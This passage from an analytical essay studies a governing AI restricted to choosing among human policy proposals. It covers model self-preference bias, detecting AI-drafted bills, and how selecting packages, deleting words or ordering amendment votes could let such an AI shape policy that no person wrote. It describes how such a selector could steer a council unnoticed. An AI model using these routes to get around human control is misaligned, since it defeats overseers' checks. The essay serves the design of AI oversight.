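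That preference is well supported for models released up to 2024, and the study of research proposals described earlier found something similar in Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5. The evidence for an additional preference for a model's own text is much weaker, but not negligible. In one test by Roytburg and colleagues, the excess was about zero for the three smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family and 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points for the three larger ones. If that pattern held more widely, a powerful governing AI could have more of this bias than the small models.

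None of these studies asked a model to choose a public policy. A long bill gives a model more substance to judge than a product description does, so style might matter less.

It is also hard to tell whether a model favours a text because it wrote the text or because it agrees with it. Żatuchin reanalysed another experiment, in which models answered questions using two passages, one written by a model and one retrieved from a collection of documents. Models relied on their own passages about 15 percentage points more than on passages by other models. But a model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

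For a city, the worse problem could be using the same model to write and choose plans. If the model wrongly treats the flood basin as safe to build on, it may write a plan that assumes so, and it would then miss the error when choosing. A different model might catch the error, but using one wouldn't remove a bias toward AI writing that both models share.

### What the bias could do to a menu

Suppose the scores of human-written plans follow a bell curve, and AI-drafted plans of the same quality score higher because of their style. The table shows how many of the top-scoring tenth of plans would then be AI-drafted.

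| AI-drafted share of the menu | Share of the top tenth if style adds half a standard deviation | Share of the top tenth if style adds one standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 20% | 36% | 55% |
| 50% | 71% | 87% |

If proposers used AI at roughly the rate seen in Sweden, a bonus of one standard deviation would make AI-drafted plans a third of the pool a quantilizer draws from. Proposers who noticed this would have a reason to start using AI, so the AI-drafted share of the menu would grow.

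This wouldn't increase hidden harm if AI-drafted plans were as safe as the others, but a city couldn't assume they were. If it had measured the average hidden harm of proposals before people began drafting with AI, the limit in Taylor's theorem would be based on an outdated figure. Councillors who use the same tool might also submit plans with the same omission. A random draw gives no protection against a flaw that every plan in the top tenth shares, as with the ten developers who all wanted cheap land.

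The city can reduce the style bias without knowing who wrote each plan. Xu and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore a resume's origin, and combining its vote with the votes of smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own text. These changes cut the bias against human-written resumes by 17% to 63%. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Some bias would probably remain, so the city should measure it before giving the AI any power. The city could write the same 50 plans in a person's words and in an AI's, check that the content matched, and compare how the governing AI scored the two versions.

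The order in which a model sees two options can also affect its choice. In the runs that recorded which description came first, the models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment decided a median of 40% of items by position alone. An AI that compares plans in pairs should therefore see each pair in both orders.

### Is a human sponsor enough?

People who think sponsorship is enough can point out that legislators have never written most of their own bills. Staff and lobbyists write many of them. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, said that much legislation comes from 20-year-old interns, so AI might be an improvement on some of them. Rosário argued similarly in an interview quoted in Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), saying that councillors often copy a similar law from another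 city and that ChatGPT does the same in its own way. If a menu can include a model bill from a software company, it seems odd to reject a better one because a chatbot wrote it.

A sponsor can also take responsibility for text that someone else wrote. In 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI. The bill stated that any errors belonged to its human authors, not the language model. Rabanos and Spaić (2026) go further, arguing in *The Death of the Legal Author* that a text can be law even if no intention lay behind its creation. If they are right, an AI-written proposal can become valid law, but its validity is not evidence of what a person would have proposed.

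Taylor's suggested base consists of actions that people are likely to take themselves, whereas a sponsor who approves an AI's plan has shown only that they saw nothing wrong with it. The AI could still have put a loophole in the plan, which is one of the dangers that restricting a governing AI to human proposals was meant to prevent. If the same model wrote the plan and then chose it, people would have done little more than prompt the model and sign the plan.

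Careful sponsors could still provide a lot of protection. Suppose 2% of AI-drafted housing plans would cause a flood, and sponsors recognized and dropped half of them. About 1% of the submitted plans would then be dangerous, the same share as in the original example. Nobody seems to have measured how often sponsors catch such errors. In Porto Alegre, neither the sponsor nor the drafting staff removed the exception for negligence, although they may have read it and approved.

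AI drafting also raises concerns about policies that contain no mistakes. Calo warns that models trained on existing laws may make new ones conform to past practice. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who regularly uses AI tools, worries that AI companies could shape their models' drafts to suit their policy interests. A company whose model drafted thousands of bills could influence more of them than an ordinary lobbyist could, and the sponsors might not realize they had been lobbied.

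Sponsorship is therefore enough if the city mainly wants somebody to answer for each plan, provided the sponsor understands and will defend it. But sponsorship doesn't justify applying a safety estimate based on human-written plans to plans drafted by AI. The city would need a separate estimate for AI-drafted plans or would have to exclude them, which requires a way to identify them.

### Disclosure rules

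The provenance of a proposal is the record of who or what wrote it. The simplest way to get this record is to ask the sponsor, as several organizations already recommend. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the name and version of the tool. But its guidelines aren't binding, and Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosures in nearly 18,000 texts. The European Union's transparency rules took effect in August 2026, but Chalmers University of Technology describes them as rather vague and notes that they exempt AI used only for editing.

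Lawmakers have good reasons not to disclose that they used AI. Rosário thought his bill would have failed if he had done so, and a congressional staffer told Politico that using AI still feels taboo. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) cites a British survey in which only 4% of people said they would trust AI to make decisions in government. A disclosure rule would work better if admitting to AI use didn't count against a proposal. Even then, a declaration would reveal only what the sponsor chose to admit, though a false one could give the city grounds to punish the sponsor later.

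The city should also withhold these declarations from the AI that chooses, because an honest disclosure could introduce a new bias. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which labelling a text as the model's own changed the score the model gave it.

Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, wants to go beyond disclosure. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December that would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making. Lawmakers could still use AI for research and analysis. This restriction is more relevant to keeping policy proposals human than a ban on AI-written sentences would be, but Krell didn't explain how anyone would determine that AI had made the decision.

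### Detectors and watermarks

Detectors can estimate how common AI writing is across thousands of texts, but they are less suited to judging whether a single sponsor used AI. Suppose a city received 1,000 plans, 100 of them with some AI-written text, and used the paragraph-level test with its British error rate. The test would wrongly flag about 21 of the 900 human-written plans. Even if it also flagged all 100 plans with AI text, about one in six flagged plans would be human-written. Suvanto and colleagues could bring the error rate close to zero with a stricter threshold, but the program then left about a tenth of the British texts unclassified.

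Their paper also cites research suggesting that detectors can be biased against people writing in a second language. If a city automatically rejected flagged proposals, it might exclude some of the residents it most needs to hear from. People can also reword an AI's text to avoid detection, and human readers usually do little better than chance at identifying AI text.

A watermark is a pattern that the AI's developer puts into its output, for example by making the model use certain words slightly more often. A clear match is good evidence that a particular model produced the text. However, the city would depend on developers to add watermarks, and a sponsor could use a model without one or reword the text until the pattern faded. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the plan.

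Neither method can determine who made the policy decisions:

| How the sponsor uses AI | Who decides what the policy does | Would a detector notice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a full plan and has AI polish the wording | The sponsor | Possibly |
| Gives AI a detailed outline and has it write the clauses | Mostly the sponsor | Probably |
| Gives AI a one-line aim, as in Porto Alegre | The AI, for most details | Probably |
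| Gets an idea from AI and writes the plan by hand | The AI suggests the aim and the sponsor decides the details | No |

Priestley's experience is close to the last case. She was using AI to compare how states protect the data they hold when it pointed her to a privacy law. She contacted a digital rights group about the law and then introduced a bill based on California's version. If she had written the text herself, a detector would have found nothing, and it is hard to see why the city should object, since she had investigated the idea before adopting it.

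### Drafting records

A record of the prompts, the AI's answers and the later edits is much more informative. The Porto Alegre document shows that Rosário asked for a ban and that ChatGPT added the exception for negligence. If a city had such a record for every plan, its inspectors could concentrate on the clauses that no person had requested. They could also estimate the average hidden cost separately for plans whose main decisions came from people and those whose main decisions came from AI.

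A sponsor could still ask a private chatbot for a plan and type the answer into the official system. The record would show the sponsor writing a finished bill with very few changes, which would be suspicious but wouldn't prove that an AI wrote it. Complete records could also expose confidential negotiations or discourage councillors from exploring unpopular ideas, so an independent office might have to hold them and open them only for an inspection.

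The city could also question sponsors before their plans go on the menu. An official might ask why the plan has a 30-day deadline, what alternatives the sponsor considered, and who would lose from the exception in the third clause. Sponsors could use AI to prepare, so good answers wouldn't prove that a person wrote the plan, but they would show that the sponsor had at least thought about its important choices. A sponsor who can't explain and defend those choices shouldn't be proposing the plan, even if they wrote all of it themselves.

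## When choosing turns into writing: amendments, bundles and recombination

Even if people write every proposal, a governing AI that chooses which proposals, or which parts of them, take effect together can produce a policy nobody wrote. Suppose the city lets its AI accept or reject each of 20 proposals separately. The AI then has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible packages, and all but 21 of them combine two or more proposals. Reviewing each combination for one minute would take a person about two years without a break, so the AI would probably adopt a package that no person had examined.

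Picking one of 20 proposals, or none, conveys at most 4.4 bits of information, while deciding on each one separately conveys up to 20 bits. If the AI can also cut clauses, and each proposal has ten, it decides whether to keep or drop each of 200 clauses. Those decisions convey up to 200 bits, which corresponds to about 1.6 × 10^60 possible combinations.

Cutting words from a proposal can make it more dangerous, just as adding them can, even though a person wrote every word that remains. Suppose a plan is to build 600 homes around the flood basin after the city finishes a drainage channel. If the AI strikes out everything after "basin", the plan becomes much more dangerous, because builders no longer have to wait for the channel.

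### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Suppose one proposal would put homes on low farmland that a pumping station keeps dry. Another would close the pumping station, which now protects only a few fields, and spend the savings on rent subsidies. If the city adopts only the first, the pumps protect the homes, and if it adopts only the second, some fields flood. But if it adopts both, the homes flood in the first big storm, at a hidden cost of 1,000 units. Each proposer assumed the rest of the city would stay the same, and an AI that scored each proposal against the existing city would make the same mistake.

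Taylor's limit on hidden costs doesn't account for this harm. Neither proposal does hidden harm on its own, so if the other 18 are also safe, the base cost is zero and the limit is zero for any q. That limit is correct for an AI that adopts one proposal, but an AI that adopts several is choosing among packages, so the city would need a base distribution over packages to calculate a limit. The table shows how often a package of randomly chosen proposals would include both the homes and the closure.

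| Proposals adopted, out of 20 | Chance of adopting both | Average hidden cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 53 |
| 10 | 24% | 237 |
| 20 | 100% | 1,000 |

For packages of ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have a limit of about 2,370 units, which is more damage than the flood itself could do. If the city instead based the distribution on packages that people had proposed, nearly all of the million packages would have a probability of zero, and the theorem would not cover them.

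Adopting several proposals can still be worthwhile. If each of 20 small projects would bring 5 units of benefit and the city could afford them all, adopting all of them would bring 95 units more than adopting one. That gain would justify the risk of a 1,000-unit disaster if the disaster's probability was below 9.5%. Twenty projects form 190 pairs, so if a single dangerous pair would cause the disaster, adopting them all is worthwhile only if fewer than about one pair in 1,900 is dangerous. That seems plausible for playgrounds and bike racks, but not for drainage, roads and housing on the same land.

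A city that adopts one proposal at a time also ends up with a combination of policies, but people can see each decision before they write the next proposal. If the city closed the pumping station in spring, a developer planning homes for the autumn and the developer's insurer would both have a chance to notice.

### Voting issue by issue

Groups of people can also approve packages that none of their members wanted. Suppose a town can afford two of three projects. One resident votes for the bus lane and the park, another for the bus lane and the clinic, and a third for the park and the clinic. Each project wins by two votes to one, so the town approves all three, a package that no resident voted for and that the town can't afford.

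Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, show that when people vote on several propositions separately, the winning combination can get fewer votes than any other. They found a real case in Los Angeles County in November 1990, where none of about 1.8 million voters facing 28 statewide propositions had chosen the combination that won in the county. Brams and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very surprising, since there were more than 268 million possible combinations of yes and no.

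Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are a stronger example, because they allowed only eight combinations. The county's voters approved two and rejected one, but fewer than 6% of them had voted for that combination. About 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three. Scarsini (1998) proves in *A strong paradox of multiple elections* that even the combinations closest to the winner can get no votes.

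A package that nobody chose can still be a reasonable compromise. In the town's vote, every resident agreed with two of the three results. Brams and colleagues prove that with three yes-or-no issues, voting on each one separately always picks the combination with the most total agreement across voters and issues. This is a good defence of the package if people's views on one issue don't depend on the others. It fails when the issues interact, since a resident who wants either the pump closure or the new homes may strongly object to getting both.

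An AI that gave each complete package a single score would avoid this paradox, because it would compare the packages directly. The paradox would matter if the AI instead predicted how residents would vote on each proposal and adopted every proposal that most of them liked. Even if it predicted every vote correctly, it could choose a package that nobody supported.

### A series of popular amendments

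Amendments can take a group even further from what it wants. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) considers policies that differ in several ways at once, such as the amounts a budget gives to different services. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. McKelvey points out that the votes can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

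Suppose three councillors each care only about the money their own district gets. Someone proposes three amendments in turn, and each time the councillors vote between the amendment and the current budget. Any money the districts lose goes to something none of the councillors values.

| Budget | District A | District B | District C | Votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40 | 40 | 40 | |
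| First amendment | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| Second amendment | 55 | 0 | 20 | A and C |
| Third amendment | 0 | 20 | 30 | B and C |

A majority approves each change, yet all three districts end up with less than they had at the start. If people had written hundreds of amendments and a governing AI decided which ones came to a vote, it could lead the council through such a series of votes without writing anything. The record would show a human author and a majority vote at every step.

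In practice this would be harder than the theorem suggests. Councillors who saw where the amendments were leading could reject the first one. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to lead a majority towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so a plausible series of votes will probably end near the centre.

*Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studied agendas with a fixed list of options. In the amendment procedure used by the US Congress and the British Parliament, members vote between two options, and the winner faces the next one on the list. The paper found that, in real voting data, changing the order usually could not make a chosen option win, although a computer could quickly find an order that worked when one existed. If one option would beat each of the others head to head, it wins in any order.

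McKelvey's theorem instead allows amendments anywhere in the range of possible policies. The comparison suggests that an AI gains less power from ordering a short, fixed menu than from a large supply of new amendments. A city that lets its AI set the order of votes should therefore keep the list of amendments short and close it before the AI sets the order.

### What a ban on amendments gains and loses

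A legislature can amend a committee's bill under an open rule, but must accept or reject the bill as written under a closed rule. In 1987 Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel explained why a legislature might want a closed rule even though it means giving up the power to amend.

In their model, a committee can spend resources to learn what a policy would do, which the legislature can't observe directly. If the legislature can amend the bill, it will use whatever it learns from the bill to write the policy it prefers. The committee then has a reason to be vague or misleading, and less reason to study the problem. A closed rule, which bars amendments, lets the committee benefit from its own expertise, so it learns more and puts more of what it knows into the bill. In exchange, the legislature accepts a policy closer to what the committee wants.

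A simplified version of the model shows the trade-off. Suppose the right number of homes for a site is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, and only the housing agency knows it. The agency always wants more than the right number. The fallback is so bad that the city would accept any plan the agency would propose. The table shows how far the result is, on average, from the right number, assuming that under an open rule the agency reveals as much as it credibly can.

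| Extra homes the agency wants | Average error under a closed rule | Average error under an open rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 21 |
| 30 | 30 | 34 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 |

Under the closed rule, the agency proposes exactly what it wants. Under the open rule, the city would subtract the homes it thought the agency had added, so the agency would add still more, and the city would learn nothing from the exact figure. An agency that wants 10 extra homes can credibly say only whether the right number is below about 27, between 27 and 93, or above 93. An agency that wants 50 or more extra can't credibly say anything, so the city does best to build 100 homes.

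If a governing AI is in the legislature's position, this is a reason to make it accept or reject plans as written, at least when proposers know more about local conditions and want nearly the same thing as the city. Kong and colleagues' estimates for New Jersey partly support this, since arbitrators learned more from offers they couldn't change, but their awards were nonetheless further from the ideal.

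The model also assumes that the legislature knows what is good for it. An AI that overestimated the value of building on the basin would use an open rule to add homes to a cautious plan. The closed rule is therefore more attractive than the table suggests to a city that distrusts its AI's values.

### Wisconsin's 400-year veto

A Wisconsin governor showed how much a selector can do with only the power to delete. Since 1930, the state's constitution has let the governor approve spending bills "in whole or in part". Legislators had been putting unrelated spending into single bills, and with the partial veto the governor no longer had to accept or reject each bill whole. Other states have similar powers, but none has interpreted them as broadly as Wisconsin, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *LeMieux v. Evers*, which describes a brief filed in the case that followed.

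In 2023 Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, proposed raising the limit on school districts' revenue by $350 per pupil in the first year and $650 in the second, with later increases tied to inflation. The Republican legislature passed increases of $325 in both years and none afterwards. Its bill applied to "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". Evers struck out words, digits and a hyphen so that the period ran from 2023 to 2425.

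The annual increase would now last 402 years, raising the limit by a total of $130,650 per pupil. Neither side had proposed this. Evers said it would give school districts predictable increases, according to WPR, the state's public radio network. The state senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly declined to vote, so the law took effect.

Two taxpayers sued, and in April 2025 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the veto by four votes to three in *LeMieux v. Evers*. The decision lists the rules that governors must follow. The bill must spend money, and what remains after the deletions must be a complete and workable law on a related subject. Voters barred governors from making a new word by striking out letters in 1990, and from making a new sentence from parts of two others in 2008, but no rule stopped governors from making a new number by striking out digits.

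The taxpayers argued that 402 years could not be "part" of two years. According to the lead opinion, the court had applied that test only when a governor crossed out a sum of money and wrote in a smaller one. The majority accepted that a 400-year change was significant but found that the constitution doesn't limit how much a partial veto can change a policy.

Justice Brian Hagedorn wrote in dissent that the court was treating bills as "alphanumeric ingredients" from which a governor could make anything. He argued that a veto is a power to refuse policies, not to create them. The dissent relied partly on a 1935 decision, which suggested that a governor could strike out only parts that were separable from the rest. Under that test, a veto would be invalid if the legislature would not have passed the remaining text on its own. The court had abandoned the test in 1978, when it let a governor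 alter a plan for taxpayers to give a dollar of their own to a campaign fund so that the dollar came from the state instead.

Both parties have used the power this way. The Republican governor Scott Walker turned a one-year moratorium on some school referendum requests into a 1,000-year one (Redman 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*).

The legislature has since gained two defences. *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority* (McCarthy, 2025) describes a second case, in which the court unanimously held that a governor can't partially veto a bill that sets aside no money. Legislators can therefore protect a new programme by funding it in a separate bill. In November 2026, 51% of voters approved an amendment that stops governors from using the partial veto to create or increase taxes or fees. The Wisconsin Legislature's ballot question also covered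 authorizing someone else to create or increase them, which matters because the 400-year veto let school districts raise the money. The amendment probably wouldn't have stopped Walker's moratorium, which created no tax.

Wisconsin's voters have restricted the partial veto three times, each time after governors found another use for it. A city that listed the edits its AI may not make would probably have to keep adding to the list too, especially if the AI was better than a governor's staff at finding gaps in it. It would be safer to list the few edits the AI may make and forbid everything else.

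### Arbitration by package or by issue

In labour arbitration, when a dispute covers several issues, some final-offer systems make the arbitrator choose one side's whole package, while others allow a separate choice on each issue (Farber and Bazerman, 1984, *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*).

Suppose a union offers to accept a cheaper health plan in return for a 6% pay rise, while the employer offers a 2% rise and the existing plan. An arbitrator who chooses separately on each issue could impose the 6% rise with the existing plan, which the employer may be unable to afford, or the 2% rise with the cheaper plan, which would leave the workers worse off than under either offer. With ten such issues there are 1,024 possible awards, and the two sides proposed only two of them.

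Choosing whole packages keeps such bargains together, but it lets each side hide an unreasonable demand in an otherwise attractive offer. A developer could do the same by putting the flood-basin homes in a plan with a new hospital. Choosing issue by issue lets the arbitrator reject the bad demand. It also lets the arbitrator split the difference by giving each side half the issues, which final-offer arbitration was meant to prevent.

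In arbitration for public employees in Iowa, the arbitrator has been able to choose a neutral third party's recommendation instead of either side's offer. A city could likewise ask an expert panel to add one compromise plan to the AI's options. The AI would still have to choose a whole plan, but the developer's hospital plan might have to compete with one that includes a hospital and no homes on the basin. Someone would have to choose the panel, whose members would become powerful proposers.

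Farber and Bazerman also had practising arbitrators decide the same hypothetical pay cases under both conventional and final-offer arbitration. The arbitrators' idea of a fair award depended on the facts in nearly the same way under both rules. If AIs are similar, forbidding edits would limit what a flawed AI could do without making its judgment any better. But the test covered only one issue at a time, so we can't tell from it which way of handling several issues works better.

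### Rules for a governing AI

The strictest rule would let the AI only adopt one whole proposal or keep the fallback. With 20 proposals, people could inspect all 21 possible outcomes. But the city would lose the benefits of combining small projects, and if a good plan had one terrible clause, the AI would have to accept or reject the whole plan.

The rule also works only within one menu. If the city has separate menus for housing, transport, drainage, schools and parks, each with 20 proposals, and the AI can choose one proposal or none from each, it has more than four million combinations to choose from. Putting proposals that affect the same land or budget on a single menu would reduce the danger, but the city would have to decide in advance which policies affect each other.

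Proposers could also mark some clauses as optional. The AI could drop those clauses but make no other changes. A plan with three optional clauses has eight versions, so 20 such plans would give the AI 160 versions to choose from, and each proposer would have agreed to every version of their own plan. The proposer, instead of a judge, would apply the separability test from Wisconsin's 1935 case. Proposers would have to check every version, and few would mark their most profitable clause as optional.

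The city could instead let proposers amend their own plans after the AI rejects them. Each plan would still have one author who could explain how its parts fit together. But proposers would try to learn what changes the AI wanted, and a detailed answer from the AI would amount to drafting. The city could limit the AI's feedback to scores on a fixed list of criteria and allow one round of amendments. Even then, a proposer could use that round to exploit a mistake in the scoring. The amended plans would also need a new inspection, since a change that looks small can have serious effects.

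Compatibility checks would let the AI adopt several proposals if inspectors found no conflict between them. At one hour per pair, checking all the pairs among 20 proposals would take 190 hours, or about 24 working days. With 100 proposals it would take 4,950 hours. Checking only pairs would also miss dangers that arise only when three policies are combined, such as when each one builds over a different one of a city's three flood basins. There are 1,140 groups of three among 20 proposals and 161,700 among 100.

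Inspectors could save time by checking only the package the AI has picked. A package of ten policies contains 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which is manageable. However, an AI that searches a million packages for the highest score is likely to find one whose benefits it overrates, and the inspectors would have to work out why. They might do better to exclude all packages that combine policies from risky areas, such as housing and drainage, although this would also rule out some good packages.

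Under a resubmission rule, any combination would have to return to the menu as a new proposal with a human sponsor. The AI would score it as a whole and could choose it only in a later round, after residents and inspectors had seen the complete text. The homes and the pump closure would appear in one document, so a drainage engineer would be much more likely to notice the conflict.

This protection would be weaker if the AI suggested the combination and a sponsor merely signed it, as when a councillor submits a chatbot's bill unchanged. The city could let only people suggest combinations, but they would miss many useful ones because they can't search a million packages. Alternatively, it could give packages suggested by the AI a separate safety estimate.

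Resubmission also takes time. If each round lasted a month, two projects that worked only together would wait at least that long while the fallback stayed in force. The delay would hardly matter for a park and a bus stop, but it could be far too long for a temporary flood barrier and the road closure needed to build it.

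## What human menus lack when conditions change fast

An AI that only chooses among proposals can do no better than the best one it receives, so it is most limited when conditions change quickly and people wrote the proposals for a situation that no longer exists. Suppose an earthquake destroys a fifth of a city's homes. Thousands of families need shelter this week, but the 100 housing plans on the city's menu are for building flats over the next five years.

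### The best of many proposals

Suppose that the value of proposals follows a bell curve, and measure each proposal in standard deviations above or below the average. For a proposal worth x to be the best of n, the other n − 1 must all be worth less. The average value of the best one is therefore:

n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of proposals worth less than x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula. The last column of the table shows what remains if a change in conditions lowers every proposal's value by 3.

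| Number of proposals | Best one before the change | Best one after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | −2.15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −1.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.85 |

After the change, the best of 100 proposals is worse than an average proposal used to be. Collecting 10,000 proposals instead of 100 improves the best one by only 1.34 standard deviations, and the city would need more than 30 million proposals of the old kind to get back to 2.51, the score of the best of 100 before the change. But if people wrote new proposals that suited the new conditions as well as the old ones suited the old conditions, the best of three new proposals would be about as good as the best of 10,000 old ones.

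These figures assume that the AI recognizes the best proposal and that the proposals are independent. If proposers' shared assumptions give the values of any two plans a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 is only 1.77 above the average before the change.

Real changes also affect some plans more than others. If the loss averages 3 but varies between plans with a standard deviation of 2, the best of 100 plans is worth about 2.6 after the change, slightly more than before. A plan for prefabricated cabins that looked mediocre last year might now be the best on the list. A city that expects surprises therefore benefits from a varied menu, including plans that seem pointless in calm times. But unusual plans may also raise the menu's average hidden harm, which determines Taylor's limit.

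### How long new proposals take

The table gives rough dates for three cases in which governments had some warning.

| | Warning | Proposal | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | August 2021 | November 2021 to June 2023 | Agreed December 2023, enforceable August 2026 |
| US bank rescue | March 2008 | April 2008 | October 2008 |
| UK emergency powers for a pandemic | 2016 | Draft bill by January 2020 | March 2020 |

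The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and a draft AI Act in April 2021 (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*). The draft regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for a system that screens job applicants and none for a spam filter. It had no adequate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses at once.

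Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and other groups pointed out this gap in August 2021. That November, the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, suggested treating such models separately. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, so most of that work came before the chatbot made the issue urgent. The European Parliament added a tiered system in June 2023. The Commission could enforce the rules only from August 2026, five years after the warning.

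Uuk sees this as successful adaptation, since lawmakers revised the bill during negotiations. But a governing AI that couldn't amend proposals would have had to choose between the 2021 draft, with its gap, and no AI law at all, unless someone submitted a better version.

Proposals can also go out of date within months. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, describes a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have covered only models costing over $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the California bill had become law, legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

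In the American bank rescue, the proposal was ready long before the decision. Swagel (2009), who worked at the US Treasury during the financial crisis, describes a "break-the-glass" memo that he and a colleague wrote after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Its four options were buying banks' bad assets, insuring those assets, buying stakes in the banks, and refinancing risky mortgages. The Treasury imagined a $500 billion fund. All four options needed approval from Congress, which had no intention of giving it while the economy was still growing.

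Calomiris and Khan (2015) report in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* that Congress took about three weeks that autumn to approve a rescue of up to $700 billion. The law passed on 3 October, and ten days later the Treasury announced that it would invest in banks directly, one of the options from the spring.

A governing AI could have picked that option in April, which is an advantage of giving a fast selector a prepared menu. But it could also have spent $500 billion on a crisis that, as far as anyone could tell then, might never come. Swagel writes that things seemed to improve for several months.

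### What governments used in 2020

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, governments mostly adjusted policies they already had. *Path dependence or steps for major reforms?* (Mäntyneva, Ketonen and Hiilamo, 2023) examined 169 social protection measures that ten rich countries introduced in 2020 and found that only 9% used an instrument the country hadn't had before the pandemic. The rest relied on existing tools, for example by raising a benefit, dropping a waiting period or letting more people claim.

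Support for jobs followed a similar pattern. According to the OECD's *Job retention schemes during the COVID-19 crisis*, countries that already subsidized reduced working hours, such as Germany, typically made their schemes more generous and easier to use. Countries without such schemes, including the UK, introduced new ones that paid for temporarily suspended jobs. Almost every OECD country ended up with a scheme, so the lack of a suitable one beforehand didn't prevent a response.

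This evidence is encouraging for an AI that only chooses, because it suggests that old policies can meet much of a new need. However, the governments could change the policies' settings, while an AI choosing among fixed proposals couldn't raise a benefit by a fifth unless someone had proposed that amount. Proposers could write adjustable plans, such as a housing allowance that officials may set anywhere between two stated limits in an emergency. The 91% also doesn't show that the old tools were the best ones, since governments may have used whatever was easiest to use. And the study covers only national cash support, which is easier to adjust than a hospital.

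Britain had a draft law ready but no strategy to go with it. After Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of a severe flu pandemic, officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. This draft was the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act, according to a government review published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). One version of the bill, in the Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2023), is dated 21 January 2020. According to the Health Foundation, the Act became law on 25 March, with powers to close schools, limit gatherings and postpone elections.

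The only UK-wide pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that the strategy didn't properly consider how to stop a virus from spreading, and that the government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Lockdown, a central policy of 2020, was not on the menu beforehand. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that lockdown was "contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to use it.

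### How fast conditions are changing in late 2026

AI is now one of the conditions changing quickly. Winter and Bullock note that engineers at some leading AI companies say current models write a significant majority of the code for the next ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the "unrelenting progress" of the most advanced models changes the risks for all organizations.

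In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform both cyberattacks and defences, and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). On 24 November the UK cyber agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A government that updated its menu of policies once a year might have had no proposals written since the rise began.

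Old proposals could still work well against these attacks. The agency said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A 2023 plan that required hospitals to install security updates promptly would be at least as valuable now, and an AI that can only choose among human proposals could adopt it at once.

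Speed and novelty cause different problems. When a familiar danger grows quickly, the city mainly needs a quick decision, and an AI with a decent menu can provide one. An unfamiliar danger is harder because the menu may contain no policy that addresses it, just as the first draft of the AI Act did not address general-purpose models.

### Keeping the fallback is a policy

When the AI rejects every proposal, the fallback affects people just as a new policy would. In March 2020 the British government relied for a week on advice to stay at home and avoid contact before imposing a compulsory lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and cites modelling in which this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it gives an idea of how much harm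 a week of the wrong fallback can do.

A fixed bar for approval makes this problem worse. Suppose the AI approves only plans worth at least 2 standard deviations more than the old average. Before the change in the earlier example, at least one of 100 plans would pass about 90% of the time. After every plan loses 3 standard deviations in value, at least one would pass about one time in 35,000. The AI would keep the fallback almost every time, even if the change had made it worse than all 100 plans.

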